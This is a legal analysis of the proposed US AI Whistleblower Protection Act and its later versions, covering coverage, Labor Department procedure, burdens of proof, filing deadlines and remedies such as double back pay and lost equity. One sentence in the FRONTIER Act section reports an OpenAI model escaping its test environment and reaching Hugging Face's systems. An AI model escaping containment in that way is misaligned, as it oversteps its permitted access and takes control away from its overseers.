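# Enforcement and Remedies in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025

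## What the bill would protect, and where it stands

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would forbid employers from punishing workers for reporting certain dangers, security lapses and violations of law connected with artificial intelligence. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025. Two California representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, introduced a companion bill in the House, H.R. 3460. Neither had become law by early December 2026. Under the bill, a worker who was punished could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department took too long, sue in federal court. Remedies would include double back pay. These protections would apply only if the bill covers the worker and the kind of report they made.

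### The gap in existing law

The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private employment. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the separate federal and state laws that offer partial protection. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Federal protections for private-sector workers generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and mostly don't cover AI safety warnings. Most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking; New York's is the exception.

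A company can do something dangerous with AI without breaking the law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in an open letter in June 2024, weeks after news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign broad non-disparagement agreements.

Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical case in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A company trains a new leading model, and a routine internal test shows that a user who bypasses its safeguards can make it plan and execute cyberattacks. The testers think the attacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds protections that its own staff consider easy to defeat, and publicly misstates the test results. An employee then tells a government agency in confidence. Bullock and Arnold concede that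 a creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but it is uncertain whether the company broke the law and whether the employee would have any legal recourse if fired. California's general whistleblower statute, which they consider the most important existing protection for workers at the leading AI companies, covers only reports of lawbreaking.

California has since enacted SB 53, a law written for AI developers. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects only warnings of "catastrophic" risk, meaning harm that would kill or injure over 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The harm reported by the employee in the hypothetical could fall far below that threshold, unless the crippled infrastructure also hurt many people.

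### Whom and what the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect "covered individuals," meaning current and former employees and independent contractors. Including contractors matters because the AI industry hires outside testers to probe its models. The bill defines an "employer" as any person or entity engaged in commerce that pays a covered individual for work. It sets no minimum size, and the employer need not be an AI company. A hospital that uses an AI model for diagnosis would count, as would a bank that uses one to screen loans.

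The worker's report must concern either an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation can be any violation of federal law, including regulations, related to or committed during the development, deployment or use of AI. A breach of state law alone would not qualify. An AI violation can also be "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This second definition is meant to close the gap, and it fits the employee in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical well, because the danger is concrete and the company has responded with safeguards that its own staff distrust.

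Read literally, though, this second branch covers only a failure to respond to the danger, not the danger itself. Suppose an engineer discovers the cyberattack capability and emails a manager the same day. The company has not yet failed to respond, so its lawyers could argue that the email described a hazard but no "AI violation". A court might well reject that argument, since it would leave the earliest and most useful warning unprotected. Still, the wording permits it, and the engineer would have a stronger claim to protection after sending a second email once the manager had failed to act on the first.

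An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" by theft or other means. A worker who reports one does not have to show that it endangered the public, broke the law, or led to a theft. But the technology must match or exceed the state of the art at the time of the lapse. Leaving a company's newest model unprotected on a shared server would therefore qualify, but doing the same with a model several generations old probably would not. The bill's definition of an "artificial system" also excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors and map navigation.

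The worker only has to reasonably believe that the conduct amounts to a violation or a vulnerability, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

It matters a good deal whom the worker tells. Outside the company, the bill would protect reports to:

- the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General;
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member or committee of Congress.

The word "Federal" does not appear in that list, so a report to a state agency seems to qualify. Inside the company, the worker may report to a supervisor or to anyone else there who the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate, stop or otherwise address the misconduct. The bill would also protect a worker who starts, testifies in or assists an official investigation or proceeding based on such information.

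The bill would not protect disclosures to journalists, campaign groups or the public. An engineer could claim protection for giving the cyberattack results to a senator but not to a newspaper, however serious the danger. The reporting itself must also be lawful.

The bill would bar employers from firing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing someone because of their report, or discriminating against them "in any other manner", whether directly or indirectly. The ban would also cover the terms of "post-employment", so former staff could invoke it if an old employer tried to punish them after they left.

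### Supporters and objections

Three Republican senators (Chuck Grassley, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley) and three Democrats (Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz) sponsored S. 1792 when it was introduced. The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley's office announced that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support. They included established whistleblower organisations, such as the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project, as well as the National Employment Law Project, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the youth-led Encode AI. The groups argued that insiders, more than regulators, have been among the first to warn about new technologies, often over conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal. Grassley said he supported the bill because too many people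 in AI "feel they're unable to speak up when they see something wrong".

Bullock and Arnold also argue that the bill would place little burden on companies. It would require no testing, licensing or paperwork and would not delay products. Employers would only have to refrain from retaliating. In return, the government might learn of risks that only a model's builders understand. As evidence that insiders remain useful even where regulators know an industry well, they cite the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. The commission's record is good evidence that insiders have useful information, but it is weaker evidence of how many AI workers would come forward under S. 1792, because the bill offers protection and redress but no reward.

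There is little documented opposition from employers. Bullock and Arnold reported no substantial industry pushback as of June 2025. They noted that Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the commentator Dean Ball, both wary of AI regulation, had reacted favourably to SB 53, which was still a bill. But S. 1792 was then only weeks old, and Bullock and Arnold warned that critics might appear later.

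They do weigh employers' interest in confidentiality, since an overly broad law could let a disgruntled worker take technical secrets to a competitor with impunity. They think the bill handles this sensibly by protecting only reports made to officials or inside the company, and by requiring the danger to be substantial and specific. They acknowledge that a worker with highly speculative fears about future harm would therefore probably have no protection. Sayidali and colleagues rate S. 1792 the strongest proposal before Congress, but think it still fails to address some of the pressures that keep AI workers quiet.

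### The later vehicles

In 2026 the sponsors tried to pass the bill as part of the annual defense authorization act, which often includes other bills because Congress treats it as one that has to pass. On 24 June, Grassley and Coons filed amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the Senate's defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. It was one of more than 200 amendments that senators filed that day. The entry in the Congressional Record (2026) gives the two names but not the amendment's subject. It ends with "ordered to lie on the table", which means that the amendment was neither adopted nor defeated and that senators may call it up later.

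Sayidali and colleagues describe an amendment that contained protections "nearly identical" to those of S. 1792 and gave them their best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but S. 1792 had covered contractors from the start.

In mid-July Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill, the intended vehicle for amendment 6115, in protest at the war in Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, under a rule that tied it to a contested voting bill. In mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed text with the Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own. The last step that can be documented for the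 amendment itself is its filing in June.

Obernolte, meanwhile, was drafting a much larger bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft stamped 2 June 2026, with no bill number. Section 113 reproduces the enforcement provisions of S. 1792 almost word for word, but it would protect different reports.

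Section 113 defines an "AI violation" as only a violation of federal law or related regulations. It drops the branch about failing to respond to a danger and the whole category of security vulnerabilities. The draft is wider in one respect, because its definition of an "artificial system" has no exception for common commercial products.

A cross-reference in the draft could also restore some of what it drops. Section 113 would protect "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of title 5 of the United States Code, the part of federal law that shields government whistleblowers. That law includes the "substantial and specific danger" standard, so a private-sector worker could argue that the cross-reference brings the standard in. An employer would reply that those paragraphs concern government employees and add nothing for anyone else. The drafters' own *Section-by-Section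 Summary*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, favours the employer's reading, because it describes section 113 as protecting workers who report "a violation of federal AI law" and does not mention dangers.

The narrower wording would reduce protection less for workers at the largest developers, because other parts of the draft would give those developers new federal duties, and workers could report violations of them. According to the same summary, section 111 would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which would cover the security of their models among other things. Developers of frontier models would also have to publish their risk assessments when they deployed a new model. If the company in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical hid its test results from that publication, it might well break federal law, and the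 employee's report would then qualify for protection. A worker at a firm without those duties would still have to identify another federal law that the employer had broken.

Section 121 of the draft could affect state whistleblower protections because it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would exempt generally applicable laws, so California's general whistleblower statute seems likely to remain enforceable. SB 53 is at greater risk, and its whistleblower provisions might survive only if a court held that a ban on retaliation does not regulate model development.

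Obernolte and Trahan then introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The legislation tracker LegiScan (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party, and a referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the four, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, sought a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems. He was responding to an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

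Whether H.R. 9925 has any whistleblower section is less certain. PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, an unofficial summary, covers registration, audits, incident reports, emergency orders and limits on state law, but mentions no protection against retaliation. It describes a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would not by itself protect a worker fired for using it. The omission is a reason to doubt that the FRONTIER Act would protect whistleblowers as S. 1792 would, but it isn't proof, because a summary can leave things out.

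The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not enacted by then lapses. Sponsors who wanted to revive S. 1792, H.R. 3460 or H.R. 9925 would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, with new numbers and committee referrals. Amendment 6115 would lapse with S. 4784 unless Congress had already included its language in a defense act.

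## From a Labor Department complaint to a federal court

Under S. 1792, a worker who suffered retaliation could sue only if the Department of Labor had issued no final decision within 180 days of the worker's complaint. For the department's handling of complaints, the Senate bill uses the procedure in 49 U.S.C. § 42121(b), which Congress enacted in 2000 for airline workers who report safety violations. That procedure sets the deadlines for each step and the burdens of proof, or what each side must prove.

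### From complaint to final order

S. 1792 sets no filing deadline of its own, so the deadline in the procedures it borrows would probably apply. That deadline gives the worker, or someone acting for the worker, 90 days from the retaliation to file a complaint. Some newer laws allow more time, such as the 180 days that OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024) lists for workers who report criminal antitrust offences.

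The department must then give written notice of the allegations and the substance of the evidence. In aviation cases, the notice goes to the person accused and to the Federal Aviation Administration. Under S. 1792, it would go to everyone named in the complaint, including the employer.

The department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) currently investigates these complaints. It must dismiss a complaint without investigating unless the worker makes an initial showing that the protected report contributed to the punishment. The employer can also prevent an investigation by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Otherwise the employer may respond in writing and present witness statements. According to *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, a note for employers by the law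 firm Conn Maciel Carey, in a typical investigation the worker may rebut the employer's response, investigators may interview managers and colleagues, and OSHA sometimes tries to mediate.

OSHA has 60 days from receiving the complaint to decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred. If it finds reasonable cause, it issues a preliminary order granting relief. Either side then has 30 days to object and request a hearing. An objection does not suspend reinstatement, so an employer might have to take the worker back while it contests the case. If nobody requests a hearing in time, the preliminary order becomes final and no court can review it. Section 42121(b) doesn't say what happens when OSHA dismisses a complaint and the worker fails to object, so it would be risky for the worker to assume that the case stays open.

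An administrative law judge who works for the department conducts the hearing. The Department of Labor's *29 CFR Part 1992 (AMLA Interim Final Rule)* (2025), written for workers who report money laundering, provides for the judge to hear the case afresh and for the department's Administrative Review Board to review the judge's decision. Section 42121(b) doesn't mention the judge or the board. It sets no deadline for the hearing, but it requires a final order within 120 days after the hearing ends.

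The losing side then has 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals, which reviews the department's decision without holding a new trial. The parties can settle at any time before the final order, but the Secretary of Labor must also agree.

### How long cases take and how they end

Many investigations run well past 60 days. According to OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the average age of its open whistleblower investigations was 151 days in fiscal 2025, down from more than 180 the year before. That average covers only unfinished cases, so it doesn't measure how long a typical investigation takes from start to finish. Still, OSHA's targets for the same measure are 260 days in fiscal 2026 and 185 in fiscal 2027, both longer than the 180 days after which S. 1792 would let workers go to federal court. The hearing and the board's review take additional time.

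OSHA completed 3,245 investigations under 25 laws in fiscal 2025. As of May 2026, the newest figures on its statistics page were from fiscal 2023. The best comparison for the AI bill is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects workers who report corporate fraud, because both let workers go to court after 180 days. The table combines six years of OSHA's Sarbanes-Oxley figures because a single year has few cases.

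| Outcome at OSHA | All laws, fiscal 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, fiscal 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Found for the worker | 23 (0.6%) | 9 (1.1%) |
| Settled | 868 (23.8%) | 156 (19.4%) |
| Dismissed | 2,154 (59.0%) | 466 (58.0%) |
| Withdrawn | 562 (15.4%) | 83 (10.3%) |
| Taken to court by the worker | 42 (1.2%) | 89 (11.1%) |
| Total | 3,649 | 803 |

OSHA almost never rules for a worker, but workers get something more often than the table shows. Employers may settle the strongest cases before OSHA rules. OSHA counts settlements as positive outcomes, though the figures don't show how much anyone received. A worker whose complaint OSHA dismisses can also try again before a judge. Even so, an AI worker should expect to need the later stages. About one in nine Sarbanes-Oxley cases moved to court while still pending at OSHA.

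An office other than OSHA might handle AI complaints. Of the 25 whistleblower laws it enforces, OSHA has proposed to keep only the workplace-safety law and transfer the other 24 to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department, along with 38 of its 114 whistleblower staff. S. 1792 assigns complaints to the Secretary of Labor and doesn't mention OSHA, so the Secretary could send AI cases to the new office without a change to the bill. The law firm Conn Maciel Carey thinks the transfer could affect the pace of investigations but considers its practical effect unknown.

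### What each side must prove

To win before the department, a worker must show that the protected report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision, though not necessarily the main one. The employer can still avoid liability by proving with clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This standard is much harder to meet than the usual one in civil cases, which requires showing only that a claim is more likely true than not.

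The leading case on these burdens is *Murray v. UBS Securities*. Trevor Murray, a bond strategist, sued UBS under Sarbanes-Oxley after the bank fired him, and won before a jury. A federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not required Murray to prove "retaliatory intent". In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that a whistleblower does not have to prove that the employer bore any ill will. An AI company would therefore be liable if it fired a well-liked engineer only because the engineer's report had upset a major customer.

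Murray's lawyers, Herbst, Ashmore and Korenbaum (2025), pointed out in *Murray v. UBS Securities* that the justices did not settle what "contributing factor" means. The trial judge had told the jury that it meant anything that tended to affect the decision in any way. In February 2025 the Second Circuit ruled 2–1 that this was too loose, and threw out the $903,300 verdict again. Judge Michael Park wrote that a contributing factor "must actually cause or help cause the termination decision" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2025). On this view, the whistleblowing must have helped to get this particular person fired, not just be the sort of thing that tends to get people fired.

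Murray asked the Supreme Court to take the case again. An *Amicus Brief* (2025) supporting Murray argued that the appeals courts had split five to one over the test, though anyone urging review has reason to emphasise disagreement. The Court declined on 24 November 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). Its refusal does not endorse the Second Circuit's decision, which does not bind courts in California, where many of the leading AI developers are based.

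The Second Circuit's test for a contributing factor is also less strict than what happened to Murray's verdict might suggest. *Ziparo v. CSX Transportation*, a railroad worker's case, describes a contributing factor as one that contributed to the punishment "alone or in combination with other factors", so several reasons can each contribute.

In a hypothetical case, a safety executive warns the head of an AI company that it is about to release a model with a dangerous hacking ability and no working safeguard. Six weeks later the company fires the executive, saying that the executive broke its rules by copying confidential files to a personal laptop. The executive admits copying the files but says that colleagues did the same without punishment, and that the company looked for a breach only after the warning.

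The executive must first show that the warning was a protected report. A general objection to the product would probably not qualify. If the warning was protected, the timing and the sudden search are good evidence that it contributed to the firing, even under the Second Circuit's stricter test. The company must then prove that it would have fired the executive for the copying alone. Records showing that it had fired three other managers for the same breach might be enough. If it had only reprimanded them, the defence would almost certainly fail.

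### Whether the same burdens apply in court

S. 1792 applies the burdens of proof from the aviation whistleblower statute to "a complaint filed with the Secretary of Labor". Its provisions on court actions cover juries and time limits, but not burdens of proof. Sarbanes-Oxley has a clause that sets the burdens of proof in court, and UBS's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) cites that clause as the source of the contributing-factor test in Murray's lawsuit.

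An employer would argue that the omission matters because Congress had Sarbanes-Oxley as a model, copied much of its structure and left this clause out. If the court agreed, it would have only the bill's ban on punishing someone "because of" a protected report. Courts often read those words to require the worker to prove that the punishment would not have happened without the report. The employer would no longer have to prove anything by clear and convincing evidence.

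This could decide the safety executive's case. The evidence might show that the warning played some part in the firing but be evenly balanced on whether the company would have fired the executive anyway. The executive would then win before the department, because the company would not have met its heavy burden of proof, but would lose in court under the employer's reading.

A worker would reply that the court action is the same claim in a different place. The bill lets the worker sue because the department is late, and it would be strange if that delay made the case harder to win. The words "because of" do not decide which test applies, since Sarbanes-Oxley uses them too. The worker could also cite *Ziparo*, which began in a federal district court. The railroad law in that case also attaches the aviation burdens to the claim that starts at the Labor Department, yet the Second Circuit applied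 the contributing-factor test to the lawsuit.

The worker's reading fits the bill as a whole better, and a court might well adopt it. But the employer's reading is closer to the bill's wording, so a worker deciding whether to move a case from the Labor Department to a jury trial in federal court could not be sure which test the jury would apply. Adding one sentence to the bill would remove the doubt. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft, written a year later, has the same omission.

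### The 180-day rule

Suppose an employer fires a worker on 1 June 2027 for making a protected report, and the worker files a complaint on the last permitted day. These would be the main dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 August 2027 | The 90-day deadline for the complaint; the worker files |
| 29 October 2027 | OSHA's 60 days to investigate end |
| 26 February 2028 | The 180th day; the worker may sue after this date if there is no final decision |
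| 1 June 2030 | Three years since the firing |
| 1 June 2033 | Six years since the firing |
| 1 June 2037 | Ten years since the firing |

The lawsuit would go to a federal district court, whatever the amount of money at stake, and either side could insist on a jury.

If the department issued a final decision on or before 26 February 2028, the worker could no longer take this route and could only ask a court of appeals to review the decision, without a jury. A contested case is unlikely to get through OSHA, a judge and the board in under six months. The greater danger is that the worker fails to object to a dismissal. If OSHA dismissed the complaint on 29 October, the worker would have until 28 November to object. If the worker let that deadline pass, planning to sue in February, the dismissal might become final and leave no court able to hear the case. Objecting would send the case to a judge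 and very probably keep it undecided until the worker could sue.

An OSHA finding after 27 January 2028, the 150th day, would not create this trap, because the 30-day period for objecting would end after day 180. Waiting too long to sue would still be risky. Read literally, the bill lets the worker sue as long as the department issued no final decision within 180 days, so a decision on day 200 would not take that right away. But the aviation procedure also bars other courts from reopening an order that a court of appeals could have reviewed, and an employer would cite that bar against a worker who sued after losing at the department.

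The worker also loses the right to sue if there is a "showing" that the worker's bad faith caused the delay. Refusing interviews or withholding documents to use up the 180 days could qualify as bad faith, but asking for a short extension to find a lawyer should not. The wording suggests that the employer would have to prove bad faith.

### The department's judges and the right to a jury

Only the worker could move a case to court under the 180-day rule, so an employer that wanted a jury would have to stay before the department's judge for as long as the worker chose to. Employers may have a constitutional objection to this. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its in-house judges to impose civil penalties for securities fraud, because the Seventh Amendment entitled the defendant to a jury.

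*Jarkesy* was not a whistleblower case, but an employer could argue that its reasoning applies to awards under the bill, because double back pay exceeds what the worker lost and so resembles a penalty. Defenders of the department's process would answer that judges have traditionally ordered reinstatement and ordinary back pay without juries. They could also cite *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which allowed OSHA's penalties for unsafe workplaces to go through an agency process and which *Jarkesy* distinguished but did not overrule. The doubling looks like the part of an award most vulnerable to this challenge. A worker who feared losing it on appeal would have a reason to move to court once the 180 days were up, since a jury trial there would remove the objection.

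### Three, six and ten years

Under S. 1792, a worker may not sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the worker learned, or reasonably should have learned, the relevant facts. Regardless of these limits, no one may sue more than ten years after the retaliation.

On the most natural reading, each limit is a separate bar and the earlier one controls. The worker fired on 1 June 2027 knew about it that day, so the right to sue would end on 1 June 2030. But the ten-year limit would then have no purpose, because nobody could sue after six years. It has a purpose only if the later date controls, which would give the worker six years, or three years from discovery if that is longer, up to a maximum of ten. Courts try not to treat part of a statute as useless, which favours the longer period. A cautious worker would still sue within three years.

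The difference would be largest for hidden retaliation. Suppose a company secretly blacklists a former contractor in June 2027, and the contractor discovers it in June 2035. The claim expired in 2033 if the earlier date controls, but the contractor has until June 2037 if the later date does, because the ten-year maximum cuts off the third year after discovery.

Neither reading may help a worker who missed the 90-day deadline. Workers can sue only after 180 days have passed since they complained to the department, so a worker who never complained cannot sue, however many of the six years remain. A worker fired on 1 June 2027 who first complained in October could argue that even a late complaint starts the 180 days. The employer would answer that the bill requires a complaint "in accordance with" the aviation procedure, which includes the 90-day deadline. The blacklisted contractor faces the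 same problem because the 90 days run from the date of the violation. The contractor would have to persuade the department or a court to count from the date of discovery instead.

Workers could object that allowing up to ten years to discover retaliation makes little sense if they must file a complaint within 90 days of it. The drafters probably combined two models. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial law, uses the same limits of six, three and ten years, but lets whistleblowers sue without first going to the Labor Department. In S. 1792, the long limits would mostly help workers who complained on time and whose cases were still undecided years later.

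The later texts do not appear to fix these problems. Section 113 keeps the 180-day rule, the bad-faith exception, the right to a jury and all three limits. Amendment 6115 probably does too, if Sayidali and colleagues are right about how closely it follows S. 1792.

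## What a worker who wins would receive

The U.S. Senate's bill would give a winning worker the same relief from the Labor Department as from a court: reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages and "any other appropriate remedy". The list closely follows the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. The relief is mandatory, so a judge could not reduce double back pay to the ordinary amount.

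### Reinstatement

Reinstatement would return the worker to the job with the seniority they would have had without the retaliation. For an AI researcher, access to unreleased models and computing power may matter more than seniority, and the bill mentions neither. An employer might restore a safety tester's title and salary but keep the tester away from the models. The department or a court could require the employer to give the tester access as another "appropriate remedy".

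When a worker can't return because the job no longer exists or the two sides can no longer work together, courts in employment cases often award front pay, which replaces future earnings. The bill doesn't mention front pay, but courts have awarded it under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which doesn't mention it either. In *Perez v. Progenics Pharmaceuticals* (2016), a federal judge in New York awarded a fired senior manager about $2.7 million in front pay, on top of roughly $1.7 million from the jury.

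The bill doubles only back pay. In *Pollard v. du Pont* (2001), a sexual harassment case, the Supreme Court treated front pay as a substitute for reinstatement, separate from compensatory damages. A worker who could not return to the job would therefore probably receive double pay for the period before judgment and ordinary pay after it.

These remedies fit independent contractors awkwardly because contractors have no seniority and earn fees instead of wages. Suppose a company hires an outside tester for six months at $20,000 a month and ends the contract after two because of a protected report. If the lost fees count as back pay, the tester would receive twice $80,000, less any savings or replacement income. If they count only as compensatory damages, the tester would receive them once. The argument for doubling is stronger, because the bill grants double back pay to every "covered individual"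 who wins, and that term includes contractors. The False Claims Act, which protects people who expose fraud against the government, has offered contractors reinstatement and double back pay since 2009. Reinstatement would probably mean restoring the remaining four months of work. A contractor who had only hoped for a renewal would have to prove that renewal was likely.

### How the doubling would work

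A worker earning $300,000 a year loses the job and is out for 18 months, earning $150,000 elsewhere in that time. The old job would have paid $450,000, so the net loss is $300,000. The result depends on whether the court doubles before or after deducting the other earnings:

| Step | Deduct first | Double first |
|---|---|---|
| Pay from the old job | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Next step | Subtract $150,000: $300,000 | Double: $900,000 |
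| Final step | Double: **$600,000** | Subtract $150,000: **$750,000** |

The bill doubles the back pay "otherwise owed", which most naturally means the amount the employer would owe without the doubling rule. In an ordinary employment case, that amount is the worker's net loss, so the wording favours $600,000.

The worker would still have two reasonable arguments for $750,000. Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, subtracts interim earnings from "the back pay otherwise allowable", and the similar phrase there clearly means the amount before the deduction. In *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), a case about double damages for defrauding the government, the Supreme Court doubled the loss before subtracting what the government had already recovered. But the Court was worried that a wrongdoer could escape doubling by repaying the basic loss just before judgment. The former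 employer couldn't do that here because the new employer pays the interim wages, so $600,000 remains the likelier result.

A smaller doubt is whether the court would add interest before or after doubling the $300,000. With $30,000 in interest, the worker would receive $660,000 if the court added it before doubling, or $630,000 if the court added it after.

The worker would also have to make reasonable efforts to find comparable work. If they turned down a suitable job, a court could deduct what that job would have paid. A worker who found an equally good job within a week would have almost no back pay to double, even if the firing was blatant retaliation. If the worker in the example could not return and kept earning $100,000 a year, two years of front pay would add $400,000, which would not be doubled.

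### Lost equity

At the leading AI companies, salary may be the smaller part of what a worker loses. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Equity usually vests, or becomes the worker's own, in stages over several years.

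If the worker in the example also forfeited $1 million in equity, its legal label would make a large difference:

| Treatment of the equity | Back pay after doubling | Compensatory damages for equity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pay | $2.6 million | None | $2.6 million |
| Compensatory damages | $600,000 | $1 million | $1.6 million |
| Too speculative to award | $600,000 | None | $600,000 |

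One sensible way to classify the equity is by when it vests. Equity that would have vested during the 18 months is pay for work the employer prevented, much like salary, so there is a good argument for treating it as back pay. Equity that vested before the firing and was then taken back by the company looks more like property and fits compensatory damages better. Equity due to vest after the judgment resembles front pay. If $600,000 of the worker's equity would have vested during the 18 months and the company had clawed back another $400,000 in vested equity, the total would be $2.2 million.

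Few rulings settle whether a fired worker can recover lost equity. In *Greene v. Safeway Stores* (2000), an age discrimination case, a federal appeals court let a fired executive recover the gains he lost on stock options. Gitau and colleagues cite a decision less favourable to workers, *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California court held that stock options are not "wages". That decision concerned state wage law, and Shah had separately won a breach of contract claim, so it is weak evidence that lost options have no remedy under a federal whistleblower law. It would still help an employer argue that equity is not back pay.

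Valuing the equity could be as hard as classifying it. Many AI companies are private, and their staff can often sell only when the company arranges a sale. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might treat the value as speculative for that reason. The valuation date also matters, because a stake worth $1 million at the firing might be worth $3 million, or nothing, by the trial. A court could avoid the valuation by ordering the company to restore the equity as an "appropriate remedy", though the worker would then lose the chance of having its value doubled.

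Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably already allows workers to recover both vested and unvested equity, but they want it to list equity expressly as part of double back pay. Under their amendment, the court would still have to decide what the equity is worth.

### Distress, reputation and punishment

Compensatory damages would probably cover emotional distress and harm to reputation. The bill mentions only litigation costs, expert witness fees and attorneys' fees, but the phrase "shall include" does not make that list exhaustive. Courts have allowed such damages under Sarbanes-Oxley, even though its reference to "special damages" is less helpful to workers. In *Halliburton v. Administrative Review Board* (2014), a federal appeals court upheld $30,000 for a whistleblower's distress and damaged reputation after the company revealed his identity to colleagues. Trevor Murray's overturned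 verdict against UBS included $250,000 for harm other than lost earnings.

Reputational harm may be especially serious in AI, where only a few companies build the most advanced models. If one of them labels a researcher disloyal, the researcher may have few comparable places to work. But this harm would be difficult to prove, since rival companies rarely explain why they did not hire someone.

Because the bill classes attorneys' fees as damages, an employer could demand that the jury decide the amount. Judges normally set fees after a trial, but the federal rules make an exception where the law requires a party to prove them at trial as part of its damages. The employer's argument would probably fail, because Sarbanes-Oxley has similar wording and judges in cases under that law routinely set fees after trial.

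The bill does not provide for punitive damages, which punish a wrongdoer beyond the victim's loss. A worker might seek them as an "appropriate remedy", but Congress expressly authorised them in the railroad whistleblower law behind *Ziparo*, which allows up to $250,000. A court would probably conclude that Congress chose double back pay here instead. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* defends that choice, arguing that double back pay serves a similar purpose and spares workers the heavy burden of proving that punitive damages are justified. Double back pay is a real advantage for a worker who loses years of salary, but not for one who quickly finds another job, however badly the employer behaved.

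### Comparison with other whistleblower laws

| Law | Back pay | Other relief for retaliation | Is an internal report enough? | Cash awards for tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 | Double | Reinstatement, compensatory damages, other appropriate remedies | Yes | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Single | Reinstatement, special damages, relief to make the worker whole | Yes | No |
| Dodd-Frank | Double | Reinstatement, legal costs | No | Yes |
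| Anti-Money Laundering Act | Double | Reinstatement, compensatory damages, other appropriate remedies | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No doubling | Attorneys' fees, temporary court orders | Yes | No |

SB 53 leaves much of the relief to the courts and to other state law. It also protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing certain serious safety risks. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

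Sanford Wadler's case shows how much double back pay can be worth to a worker who reports internally. Wadler was the top lawyer at Bio-Rad Laboratories, a California maker of laboratory equipment. In 2013 he told the board's audit committee that he suspected bribery in China, and the company fired him a few months later. In 2017 a jury awarded him $2.96 million in back pay and $5 million in punitive damages. The judge doubled the back pay under Dodd-Frank, bringing the total to $10.92 million before interest and legal fees.

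The Supreme Court then decided *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a real estate company, had reported suspected securities violations to senior managers but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Dodd-Frank defines a "whistleblower" as someone who reports to the commission, and the Court unanimously held that the law's ban on retaliation protects no one else. Wadler had also not gone to the commission before Bio-Rad fired him, so in 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, removed the doubling, which cost him $2.96 million. He kept the other $7.96 million because he had also won under California's common law, which forbids firings that violate public policy.

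S. 1792 would avoid this result because it has no definition like Dodd-Frank's and protects workers who report only inside the company. If an AI company fired its top lawyer for telling its audit committee about suspected illegal exports of AI technology, the lawyer could receive the doubled back pay without having contacted the government. However, the bill requires that anyone who receives an internal report, other than a supervisor, "work for" the company. The company might argue that outside directors do not, so telling the chief executive as well would be prudent.

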